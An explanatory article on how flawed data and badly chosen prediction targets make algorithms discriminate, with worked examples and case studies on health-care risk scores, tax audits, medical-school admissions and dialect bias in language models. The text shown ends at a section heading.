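# How flawed evidence makes algorithms discriminate, and how such bias is found and corrected

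## How data become evidence for a decision

Algorithmic discrimination is the unfair disadvantage that members of a group suffer when a computer system makes or guides decisions about people. Banks, hospitals, employers, welfare offices and courts use such systems to decide whom to lend to, treat first, interview, investigate or release. Most of these systems contain a predictive model, a formula that a computer derives from records of past cases and applies to new ones. If the records give a false picture, the model can disadvantage women, an ethnic minority or disabled people even if nobody intends harm and the model passes every test its developers set. *Misguided evidence* is a conclusion that an algorithm draws from data that are wrong, skewed or unsuited to the question.

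### From a loan file to a refusal

A hypothetical lender wants a model to screen applications for personal loans. It wants to know whether each applicant is creditworthy, meaning willing and able to repay. Creditworthiness is the *construct*, the quality the decision should be based on. A construct often can't be observed directly, so the lender's analysts use a stand-in they can count, namely whether a borrower fell 90 days behind within two years. This stand-in is the *target*, the quantity the model will learn to predict. Under this target, someone who missed three payments while in hospital and then repaid everything counts as a defaulter, while someone who skipped meals to keep up the payments does not.

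*Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) discusses the same difficulty in universities that predict "student success". Success could mean grades, salary after graduation or the respect of fellow students, and each choice can favour different people. The year in which grades are measured also matters. If minority students face extra obstacles when they arrive, a university that awards places or money by predicted first-year grades may treat them worse than one that uses predicted second-year grades.

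Next the analysts pull the files of past borrowers. Each file records whether the borrower defaulted, and this recorded value of the target for one person is the *label*. Labels can be wrong, and when the errors run against one group more than another, the result is *label bias*. This may happen if clerks at some branches entered a default after one missed payment and clerks elsewhere waited for three. Applicants the lender turned away have no label, because it never learns whether they would have repaid. Researchers use the term *selective labels* when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes can be observed.

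The files also contain *inputs*, the pieces of information that the model uses to make its prediction: income, debts, years in the current job, postcode. The law forbids discrimination on certain characteristics, such as race, sex, age or disability, and these are *protected attributes*. Deleting them from the file does not remove the information. In a segregated city a postcode may reveal a borrower's ethnicity, and an input that reveals a protected attribute is a *proxy*. (Many writers also say "proxy" for a target that replaces the construct. The word "stand-in" keeps the two apart.)

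During *training*, a computer adjusts the weight of each input until the predictions come as close as possible to the labels. It fits the labels rather than creditworthiness itself, because it has no other information about creditworthiness. The finished model gives each new applicant a *score*, in this case an estimated probability of default. The lender then sets a *threshold* and refuses applicants who score above it. If a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $4,000, the lender breaks even at a default probability of one in five, because 0.8 × $1,000 equals 0.2 × $4,000. The threshold depends on whose losses are counted. A consumer group that also counted the harm to good borrowers who are wrongly refused would set it higher.

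The last step is the *action*, which could be a refusal, a higher interest rate or a talk with a loan officer. The same score can do harm or good depending on the action. Fazelpour and Danks similarly note that a prediction that leads one university to reject a student may lead another to offer the student extra support.

### Counting the errors

Before using the model, the lender tests it on 2,000 old loans left out of the training data. These borrowers all got their loans, so there is a record of how each loan turned out. Suppose the model gives only two scores, 10% and 60%, and flags the people who score 60%, whom the lender would now refuse.

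| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulted, flagged | 120 | 240 |
| Defaulted, not flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Repaid, flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Repaid, not flagged | 720 | 540 |
| All borrowers | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome in question: 20% of group A defaulted and 30% of group B. The *selection rate* is the share of a group that the model picks out, here 20% and 40%. (In hiring, where it is good to be picked, the same term means the share of applicants who get through.)

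The *true positive rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags. It flags 120 of the 200 defaulters in group A, or 60%, and 240 of the 300 in group B, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags. In this case, the lender would refuse 80 of the 800 good borrowers in group A, or 10%, and 160 of the 700 in group B, or about 23%.

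A model is *calibrated* if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. This model is calibrated because, in both groups, six in ten of the flagged borrowers defaulted, as did one in ten of the others. The lender can therefore truthfully say that a score means the same for everyone. But good borrowers in group B can truthfully reply that they are more than twice as likely as those in group A to be wrongly refused. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, only a perfectly accurate model could satisfy both sides when base rates differ.

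But all these rates depend on the labels. Suppose that 80 of the 240 flagged defaulters in group B had only paid late, at branches where clerks were quick to write "default". Then only 40% of the flagged borrowers in group B actually defaulted, the model is not calibrated, and the group's false positive rate is 31% (240 out of 780). The lender's test would reveal none of this, because the same clerks supplied the labels for both training and testing.

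### One of six concerns

The phrase "misguided evidence" comes from *The ethics of algorithms* (Mittelstadt, Allo and colleagues, 2016), written to map the ethical debate about algorithms. The paper begins with much the same sequence as the lender's, in which an algorithm turns data into evidence for a conclusion and the conclusion triggers an action. Because part of this happens without a person in control, it becomes hard to say who is responsible.

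From this they derive six concerns, three of them about evidence. Evidence may be *inconclusive*, because a model draws probabilities from correlations, and a score of 60% does not prove that an applicant will default. It may also be *inscrutable*, when nobody can follow how the data led to the conclusion, or *misguided*, when the data themselves are flawed. Two concerns are about effects: *unfair outcomes*, and *transformative effects*, which are gradual changes in how people understand and organise the world that can erode autonomy and privacy. The last, *traceability*, is the difficulty of finding what caused a harm and who is responsible for it.

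The principle behind misguided evidence is that conclusions can only be as reliable and neutral as the data they are based on. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI*, which adopts the map, links this principle to the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out". Good data do not guarantee a good conclusion, however. Flawless records of default would not help a lender that had chosen the wrong outcome to predict.

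Bias can also arise during measurement and training, rather than merely passing from the world to the model as the saying suggests. Fazelpour and Danks point out that biased measurement can create a difference where none existed. For example, if assessors underrate one of two equally good students and later decisions rely on that rating, the gap eventually becomes real. In *Algorithmic Bias*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Birhane (2026) lists the idea that data are the only source of bias among the field's "perpetual myths". Training can add bias if it treats all errors alike, because a model can then do badly on a small group with almost no effect on its overall result.

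Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues later updated the map in *The Ethics of Algorithms*. They searched the literature from November 2016 to March 2020, found 4,891 papers, reviewed 118 in full and kept all six concerns. On misguided evidence, they give more weight to the habits of developers, who focus on whether an algorithm performs its task and tend to overlook the society around it. They also argue that more data will not solve the problem. In the loan example, ten times as many files from the same clerks would only reproduce the clerks' habits with more statistical confidence.

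Mittelstadt and colleagues also distinguish bias from discrimination. Bias is a property of the decision process, and discrimination is one of its effects, an adverse and disproportionate impact on a group. A skewed model that nobody uses is therefore biased but does not discriminate. Conversely, the Council of Europe notes that an action can be discriminatory solely because of its effect on a protected class, even if the evidence for it was conclusive, open to scrutiny and well founded.

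In lending, a bank's model with accurate data and no information on race may still score Black applicants lower on average, because the average Black American has less wealth and a lower income than the average white American. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that if past injustice produced this gap, a bank that acts on it carries the injustice forward. In her view, this gives the bank a moral reason not to act on the gap, though other reasons may outweigh it. The philosopher Benjamin Eva starts from nearly the opposite intuition, that giving two groups the same rating is unfair when one really does carry more risk. Better data can show whether the difference in risk is real, but they cannot settle this dispute, because both sides accept the data.

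Birhane's definition of algorithmic bias covers unjust and discriminatory outcomes as well as faulty processes, and much of the literature also treats the two together.

### Where bias comes from, and by what standard

Worry about computers and lending is old. Birhane traces it to Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who developed an early banking system for Bank of America in the 1950s and came to think that computerisation helped large institutions to harden existing hierarchies. The classification that most authors still cite dates from 1996, when Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published *Bias in Computer Systems*. They sorted bias by its origin:

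- *Pre-existing bias* has its roots in social institutions, practices and attitudes. The clerks who were quick to write "default" about one group would be a case.
- *Technical bias* arises from technical constraints. Perhaps the lender's form has room for only one employer, so that an applicant with three part-time jobs looks poorer than she is.
- *Emergent bias* appears in use. The lender might take over a rural bank and apply its model to farmers, whose income arrives once a year.

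*A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) applies this typology to machine learning, arguing that it is too narrow to focus on bias already in the data. Many systems update themselves from people's responses, such as clicks and likes, and this feedback can amplify an early skew. Tsamados and colleagues describe a slower feedback loop in COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. One of its inputs is the criminal history of a defendant's friends. Convicted friends raise the score, a higher score makes prison more likely, and each new conviction then counts against the next friend who comes to court. This is an inference from the tool's design and does not show how strong the loop is in practice.

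Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" as a neutral term for deviation from a standard, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In the figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of US aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions are statistically biased relative to the population. Whether either is morally biased depends on what the share of women should be and how it came about. Standards can also conflict within one model. If a lender drops an informative input because the law forbids its use, its model meets the legal standard but departs from the statistical one. Danks and London also describe a case for deliberately skewing the training data of a model that allocates health care, so that the model does not prolong an injustice.

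Fazelpour and Danks deny that there is a neutral way to choose whose standard counts. A developer who picks the measure of success for a model has already ranked some values above others, and reasonable people will rank them differently. Birhane summarises some critics who distrust the word "bias" because it is so abstract that it makes racism sound like a technical accident for which no one is to blame. This is a fair complaint about loose usage, but Danks and London partly answer it by requiring anyone who alleges bias to say by which standard.

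Whether evidence is misguided depends on how well it matches the construct, meaning what the decision-maker wants to know. The lender wanted to know who would repay, so its evidence is biased if it is less accurate about repayment for one group than for another, regardless of what a just distribution of credit would look like.

### Six ways for the evidence to fail

1. The target is a convenient stand-in. A default within two years is easy to count, but it may match creditworthiness less well in one group than in another.
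2. The labels come from past human judgements, such as a loan officer's rating of "good risk", prejudice included.
3. Records exist only where someone looked. The lender has repayment records only for people it accepted.
4. A group is scarce in the data. With few files on recent immigrants, the model's predictions for them may be little better than guesses.
5. An input is less accurate for some people, as when a credit file omits years of rent paid on time.
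6. An input is a proxy, and a postcode brings ethnicity back into a decision from which the lender had removed it.

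## Predicting a convenient stand-in for what matters

Data scientists use the term *problem formulation* for turning a loose aim, such as "find good employees", into a target. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes an employer who defines good employees as those who are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, the employer's model will put them at a disadvantage even if they outperform their colleagues in other ways. Even perfectly accurate attendance records would measure punctuality rather than performance.

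### How an accurate model fails one group

Suppose a hospital can offer extra nursing care to four of ten patients and wants to pick those who need care most. Let N be the yearly cost of all the care a patient needs, and C the cost that appears in the records. Patients in group A get all the care they need, so for them C = N. Patients in group B miss some of it, perhaps because they live far from a clinic or can't take time off work. For them C = N − g, where the access gap g is the cost of the care they miss. The hospital has no record of N, so it trains its model to predict C.

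Assume that the model predicts C without any error. Among patients with the same predicted cost s, those in group A need care worth s, while those in group B need care worth s + g. With a gap of $3,000, the ten patients look like this:

| Care needed (N) | Recorded cost, group A | Recorded cost, group B |
|---|---|---|
| $14,000 | $14,000 | $11,000 |
| $12,000 | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $7,000 |
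| $8,000 | $8,000 | $5,000 |
| $6,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 |

If the hospital allocates places by need, each group gets two. If it allocates them by predicted cost, group A gets three and group B gets one, and a patient who needs $12,000 of care is passed over for one who needs $10,000. Yet every prediction was correct, and the model is calibrated for cost across the groups.

The harm arises because the records fall further short of need for one group than for the other. If everyone's records fell short by $3,000, the ranking would stay the same. If the gap varied from person to person regardless of group, some sick patients would still miss out, but neither group would miss out more often. A proportional gap could do more damage than a fixed one. If group B received a quarter less care than it needed, the shortfall would be $1,500 for a patient who needs $6,000 and $3,500 for one who needs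 $14,000, so it would be largest among the people the hospital is looking for.

The model can reproduce the gap even if its inputs don't include each patient's group. Last year's bills are usually among those inputs, and a patient who got too little care last year will probably get too little next year.

### Medical spending as a stand-in for illness

Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial model's inputs, target and scores together. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), had access to all three for a model that American hospitals use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The paper did not name the product, but KFF Health News'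 *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identified the developer as Optum, and Government Technology identified the product as Impact Pro.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary-care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The model predicted each patient's total medical spending in the following year from the previous year's insurance claims. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put patients forward for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked their doctors to consider it if they scored above the 55th.

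The model predicted its target, cost, well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The researchers then compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Counting conditions does not distinguish mild from severe diabetes, so the researchers also checked laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had worse diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

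The spending data contained a gap like g in the example. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients also had lower spending on inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis.

An auditor who compared only average scores might have concluded that the model favoured Black patients, because their average score was slightly higher than that of white patients. Black patients in the sample also cost more overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540 for white patients) because they were sicker.

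Lack of insurance cannot explain the gap, since everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on other barriers, such as transport, jobs and child care, and on patients' mistrust and doctors' unequal treatment of them. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. The 2019 data do not show how much each of these causes contributes.

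To gauge the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those whom the hospital would automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures are shares of the places, although the paper's abstract can be read as giving the share of Black patients who would get help. The swaps also relied on the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a working model would have to predict, so the 46.5% is better read as a measure of the distortion than as a forecast of what a repaired model would achieve.

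### The case for cost

There were good reasons to choose cost. Insurers already record it, and Obermeyer himself called it "a very efficient way to summarize" a person's health needs, as quoted in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. It was also the industry's standard, and the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted it. The programmes were partly meant to save money, and the patients in the study came under contracts that, as Government Technology explains, pass the financial risk of care to doctors and hospitals. Optum, quoted in *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm*, replied that the researchers had confirmed that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do".

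Predicting spending is enough for some purposes, such as setting an insurer's premiums or reserves. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026), which discusses actuarial models, accepts predicted spending for these uses but warns that it may be the wrong criterion, on its own, for choosing who gets extra care.

Total cost is a doubtful guide even for a hospital that cares only about savings. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management raises spending on primary care and help at home, and works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital. A hospital that wants to save money should therefore look for patients with high *avoidable* costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

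The researchers tested this by training three new models in the same way, without race as an input, and changing only the target. They used two thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing. The table shows how much of each outcome the patients with the top 3% of scores accounted for, and what share of those patients were Black.

| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
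|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The group's share of total costs fell from 16.5% to 12.1%, which matters to anyone forecasting a budget, but its share of avoidable costs hardly changed. The model trained on avoidable costs was better than the total-cost model at finding those costs, and the Black share of its top group was 1.5 times as large. On these figures, a hospital could save money and also treat Black patients more fairly.

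The number of chronic conditions is also a stand-in for need. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations, concedes that patients must see a doctor to get a diagnosis. The count therefore probably misses more illness among people with poor access to care. If so, the true difference at the 97th percentile was larger than the recorded 4.8 against 3.8. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical decision systems before deployment, rules out measures of need that carry the same access barriers as the data under audit, a requirement that a count of recorded diagnoses only partly meets.

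All three targets also rest on the assumption that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. Some very ill patients may gain little from an extra nurse, and some moderately ill patients may gain a lot. To find out, a hospital would have to estimate how much the programme helps each kind of patient. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that estimating this benefit is the real problem, and that health systems solve an easier one when they predict need instead.

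### Doctors, the manufacturer and regulators

Doctors saw information from patients' records before deciding on enrolment, so they could have corrected the scores, but they corrected very little. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. A random draw among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have produced 26.9%. The enrolled patients were also no sicker than a random draw, accounting for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, against 3.4% for the random draw. Administrative rules, such as those on nursing-home residents, also affected who could enrol.

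The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The two teams then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that such bias can be fixed without new statistical techniques, though finding a better target takes knowledge of the field and repeated experiments. The 84% figure comes from a first trial of a new target and does not measure what happened to patients afterwards.

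After publication, New York's regulators told the company to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Milliman (2020), which also makes risk models, used the paper's definition of bias to test its own products.

Health systems also asked the researchers for help. Chicago Booth's *Holding algorithmic bias at bay* describes an initiative, founded in November 2019, that examines the algorithms such organisations use and often finds the same fault. The *Playbook*, which draws on work with dozens of organisations, calls predicting the wrong target the most common source of bias its authors have met. Many of these organisations sought out a team known for finding this fault, so the *Playbook*'s claim is not an estimate of how common it is in general.

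The *Playbook* gives everyday examples of this mistake. A clinic that predicts missed appointments wants to know who will choose not to come, but its records also count people who could not get there. A model meant to predict the onset of heart failure may instead predict when a doctor will bill an insurer for it.

Emergency triage is a more serious case. Nearly every emergency department in the United States ranks arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which combines a nurse's judgement of urgency with a forecast of the resources the patient will use. Resource use varies with race and insurance as well as illness. At one large academic medical centre, emergency doctors and nurses listed the critical conditions they would not want to miss, and Obermeyer and colleagues searched the records for these conditions. The index identified them much more often in white patients than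 in Black patients. The team paid particular attention to missed cases because a rapid first assessment is cheap even when it proves unnecessary, whereas a place in a care-management programme is expensive and scarce.

In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) revisited the choice between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as the target. They estimated how many records a model would need to learn the patterns in each racial group. Among high-risk patients, this number differed clearly between Black and white patients when the target was either kind of cost. When the target was chronic conditions, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Among low-risk patients, differences remained with every target. The method shows whether the two groups' records have become more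 alike, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of their health.

### Inputs that make a wrong target worse

Sometimes an organisation has only the stand-in to train on. The *Playbook* advises it to worry about the model's target rather than its inputs, because a biased target makes the model biased whatever inputs it uses. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that the inputs can still change how much harm a biased target does.

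Researchers trained two models to predict cost, using artificial records that Obermeyer's team had released to imitate the confidential originals. One model used all 150 available inputs, including demographics and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The researchers then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The model with fewer inputs selected more of these patients at every programme size they tried, and it also selected more Black patients.

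The ten patients in the earlier table show why. Suppose the hospital's model used each patient's diagnoses but not their past bills or their group. It could not distinguish between the two patients who need $12,000 of care, one of whom costs $12,000 and the other $9,000, so its best prediction for both would be the average, $10,500. It would be wrong about both patients' costs, but it would rank all ten correctly by need. Adding last year's bills would improve the cost predictions but make the ranking worse.

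Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a rule. An analyst should exclude an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it is positively related to the stand-in and negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse. An analyst who lacks data on the true outcome cannot check the second relationship and has to assume it. If that data is available for everyone, training on the true outcome directly usually works better. The rule is most useful when, for example, a hospital can measure need properly for only a small sample of patients.

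### Tax audits and benefit fraud

Government agencies face the same choice of target when they look for people who break the rules. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, describes a British model for detecting welfare fraud. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the Department for Work and Pensions used any inaccuracy in a claim as its target. A claimant who misread the form therefore got the same label as one who lied. Independent investigations later found uneven errors across groups, including by age and disability. The mixed label is a plausible cause, but those findings alone do not prove it. (Arrest, as a stand-in for crime, raises a related difficulty, because it also depends on where the police patrol.)

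A study of American tax audits better isolates the effect of what an algorithm is set to predict. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and neighbourhoods. Much of the disparity arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low incomes. An audit usually freezes these claimants' refunds until it ends.

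To find out why, the researchers used audits of randomly chosen returns, which reveal errors even among people the IRS would not normally pick. They simulated two ways of selecting credit claimants while keeping the overall audit rate at 1.45%. If the IRS used a model that predicted overclaimed credits, it would audit 2.84% of Black claimants and 1.09% of the others. Using a model that predicted all underreported tax would reverse the disparity, and the IRS would audit 0.45% of Black claimants and 1.71% of the others.

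Credits often depend on children, and Black claimants' returns more often contained mistakes about which children they could claim. But the largest sums came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black. Even if the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed credits, it would have audited 2.31% of Black claimants and 1.23% of other claimants. Prediction errors probably widen that gap.

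Unlike medical spending in the hospital case, which is a distorted measure of need, overclaimed credits are a real part of the tax that people fail to pay. The IRS's public documents describe its main selection programme for these claimants as a search for people ineligible for credits, so the narrow target reflects a policy. It also keeps audits cheaper. Elzayn and colleagues put the cost of an audit at $369.70 for a claimant with substantial business income and $23.09 for other claimants. Targeting all underreported tax would raise the cost of these audits nearly tenfold. The additional tax detected would far exceed that cost, but unless the IRS hired more examiners, it might have to audit fewer people.

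## Learning from past human judgements

Many labels record someone's opinion rather than something that happened, as a hospital bill does. They may record whom a selector invited to interview, how a manager rated an employee, or which comments a moderator considered abusive. A model trained on past interview decisions, for example, learns which applicants were chosen, and they may not have been the most suitable.

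A hypothetical college has files on 600 past applicants, 300 from group A and 300 from group B. The groups are equally qualified, each with 100 people at each of three grade levels (high, middle and low), but the college's selectors invited more people from group A at every level.

| Grades | Invited from group A | Invited from group B |
|---|---|---|
| High | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Middle | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
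| Low | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| All | 160 of 300 | 100 of 300 |

The college trains a model to predict invitations from grades and place of birth, which in this example reveals the group. For each kind of applicant, the most accurate score is the share that the selectors invited. A group A applicant with middle grades therefore scores 60%, and an equally good applicant from group B scores 30%. Next year 600 similar people apply, and the college again has 260 interviews to offer. It works down from the highest score, inviting all 200 people with high grades and then 60 of the group A applicants with middle grades. Group A gets 160 interviews and group B gets 100, the same as before.

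Individual applicants fare differently, however. The selectors were inconsistent, so 30 people in group B got through with middle grades and 30 missed out with high ones. Under the model, everyone in group B with high grades gets an interview and nobody in that group with middle grades does. Training averages out the selectors' inconsistencies and keeps the preference they shared. The gap between the groups would also grow if the college invited everyone who scored above 50%, because group A would get 200 interviews and group B would still get 100.

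An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the bias and might even give the biased model a higher score. With the 50% threshold, that model agrees with the selectors on 480 of the 600 old files. A model that used only grades would invite the 200 people with high grades and agree with the selectors on 460 files. A developer who treated past decisions as correct would therefore reject the model that treats both groups alike.

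The selectors might object that they saw merits in group A's files that grades don't capture. The college could check this against students' later exam results, but it has those only for people it admitted.

### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the initial screening of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school's assessors rejected three quarters of applicants from their written applications, and about 70% of those who reached an interview got an offer. Most of the selection therefore happened at the stage Franglen wanted to automate. He hoped to save time and make the decisions more consistent.

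Franglen studied how his colleagues chose applicants, and he adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) stressed in *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal, that the program added no new bias and only reflected existing bias.

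Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered how it worked in late 1986. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020), he recalls passing an office where an administrator was entering an application, and asking him to change two fields. The applicant scored 19 as a white man, which meant an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. Collier was writing from memory 34 years later, but the 18-point difference matches IEEE Spectrum's account, which gives a penalty of 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for women.

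Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated racial discrimination. The commission found the school guilty of discrimination and estimated that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or race. Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988) records a minister telling Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven. The school later offered places to three people it had turned down.

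The student body at St George's showed little sign of a problem, since about 12% of students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. In *Figure it out*, Younge (1995) explains that many of these St George's students came through "clearing", the late round in which British universities fill empty places once exam results are known. Clearing supplied 37% of St George's non-white entrants and 11% of its white ones. This suggests that the first sorting had undervalued applicants who went on to get the grades.

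The school said that nobody had raised the racial element when it reviewed the program. But Collier cites an internal memo showing that the administrator, William Evans, had reported it in 1984 and that his manager had told him to keep it confidential.

St George's has become a standard example of biased training data, and *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* describes the school's old admission files that way. Franglen actually wrote and adjusted the rules himself, but the effect was the same because he measured their success against past choices. The written rules gave the commission unusually clear evidence it would not have had if the same preferences had stayed in the selectors' heads.

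### Amazon's recruiting tool

The evidence about Amazon's tool is much weaker, because it comes from a press report. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five people who knew the project and spoke to Reuters anonymously. They said a team in Edinburgh had been working since 2014 on software that would give applicants one to five stars. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them on résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

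By 2015, according to these sources, Amazon realised that its ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon made the models neutral towards these terms but could not rule out that they would sort people by sex in other ways. It disbanded the team by early 2017.

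Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin gives no figure for the size of the gap and identifies nobody who lost a job because of it. The sources also said that the models often recommended unqualified people, almost at random, so bias was not the only reason for ending the project.

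The report does not establish whether the tool copied recruiters' prejudice, although people often cite it as an example of software doing so. The report describes models that learned from past applicants' résumés, but does not specify whether the labels were hires, ratings or something else. If the models learned only what a typical applicant's résumé looked like, the shortage of women among applicants could have produced the bias even if no recruiter had preferred men.

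### Ratings by annotators

Developers of content filters often pay people, called *annotators*, to label examples, for instance by marking comments as toxic. If annotators mistake a dialect for aggression, a filter trained on their labels will remove more of what speakers of that dialect write. Developers increasingly use a *language model*, such as the one behind ChatGPT, as the annotator. A language model is a program trained to predict the next word in large amounts of human-written text.

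Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, measured this kind of bias in 19 language models from nine organisations. He wrote 15 short self-introductions and 20 messages, each in two versions with the same content. One version was in standard American English and the other in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with consistent rules of its own. On average, the models labelled the dialect version of a message as toxic 9 percentage points more often, and as angry 15 points more often. The toxicity gap appeared in all but one model and the anger gap in all 19, though the anger gap was statistically significant in only nine.

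The gap was far larger when the models judged whether an introduction had a professional tone. They answered yes 77 points less often for the dialect version. Someone could defend this label by arguing that "professional" partly means "in standard English", but that argument does not work for anger or toxicity, because both versions of a message express the same thing.

Researchers usually check automatic labels against a small sample of human labels. Törnberg doubts that this check would reveal the problem, and it could not if the human annotators reacted to the dialect in the same way.

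### Paired tests of language models

Language models learn from human judgements at two stages. They first train on text that contains its writers' opinions, including their prejudices. Developers then use *human feedback*, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. An employer can ask the finished model whom to interview, even though it never trained on that employer's decisions. Because researchers have no hiring labels to inspect, they test the model's answers for bias.

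The main method is the *paired test*, in which researchers submit the same file twice, changing only a cue to the person's identity, such as a name, a dialect or a stated sex. Collier did this at St George's by changing two fields. Economists have long tested human employers this way. In an American experiment from 2004, fictitious applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names and equivalent résumés.

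The gap is (*b* − *c*) / *n*, where *n* is the number of pairs, *b* is the number in which only the white-named applicant gets a callback, and *c* is the number in which only the Black-named applicant does. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran 24,024 such pairs through GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Only the white-named applicant got a callback in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named applicant did in 443, so the gap was 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. Both applicants got the same answer in the other 94% of pairs.

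A paired test detects only the effect of the cue that researchers change. A model that rejected everyone with a career break would pass a test that changed only names and sex, even though career breaks are more common among women.

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) used dialect as the cue. The study's material included 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a standard English translation. The researchers asked language models to describe the tweets' writers, match them with jobs and judge them in imaginary trials. The models tended to link the dialect with less prestigious jobs. When a tweet was the only evidence in a trial, they convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers. Among defendants already guilty of murder, they sentenced 27.7% of dialect speakers and 22.8%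 of standard English speakers to death. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the newest of the 12 models tested was an early GPT-4.

No court would decide a case on one tweet, so these percentages show an association in the models rather than how the models would judge a full case file. The researchers' comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, is more informative. GPT-3.5 described African Americans much more favourably when asked about them by name, but its associations with the dialect did not significantly improve.

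### Audits of hiring

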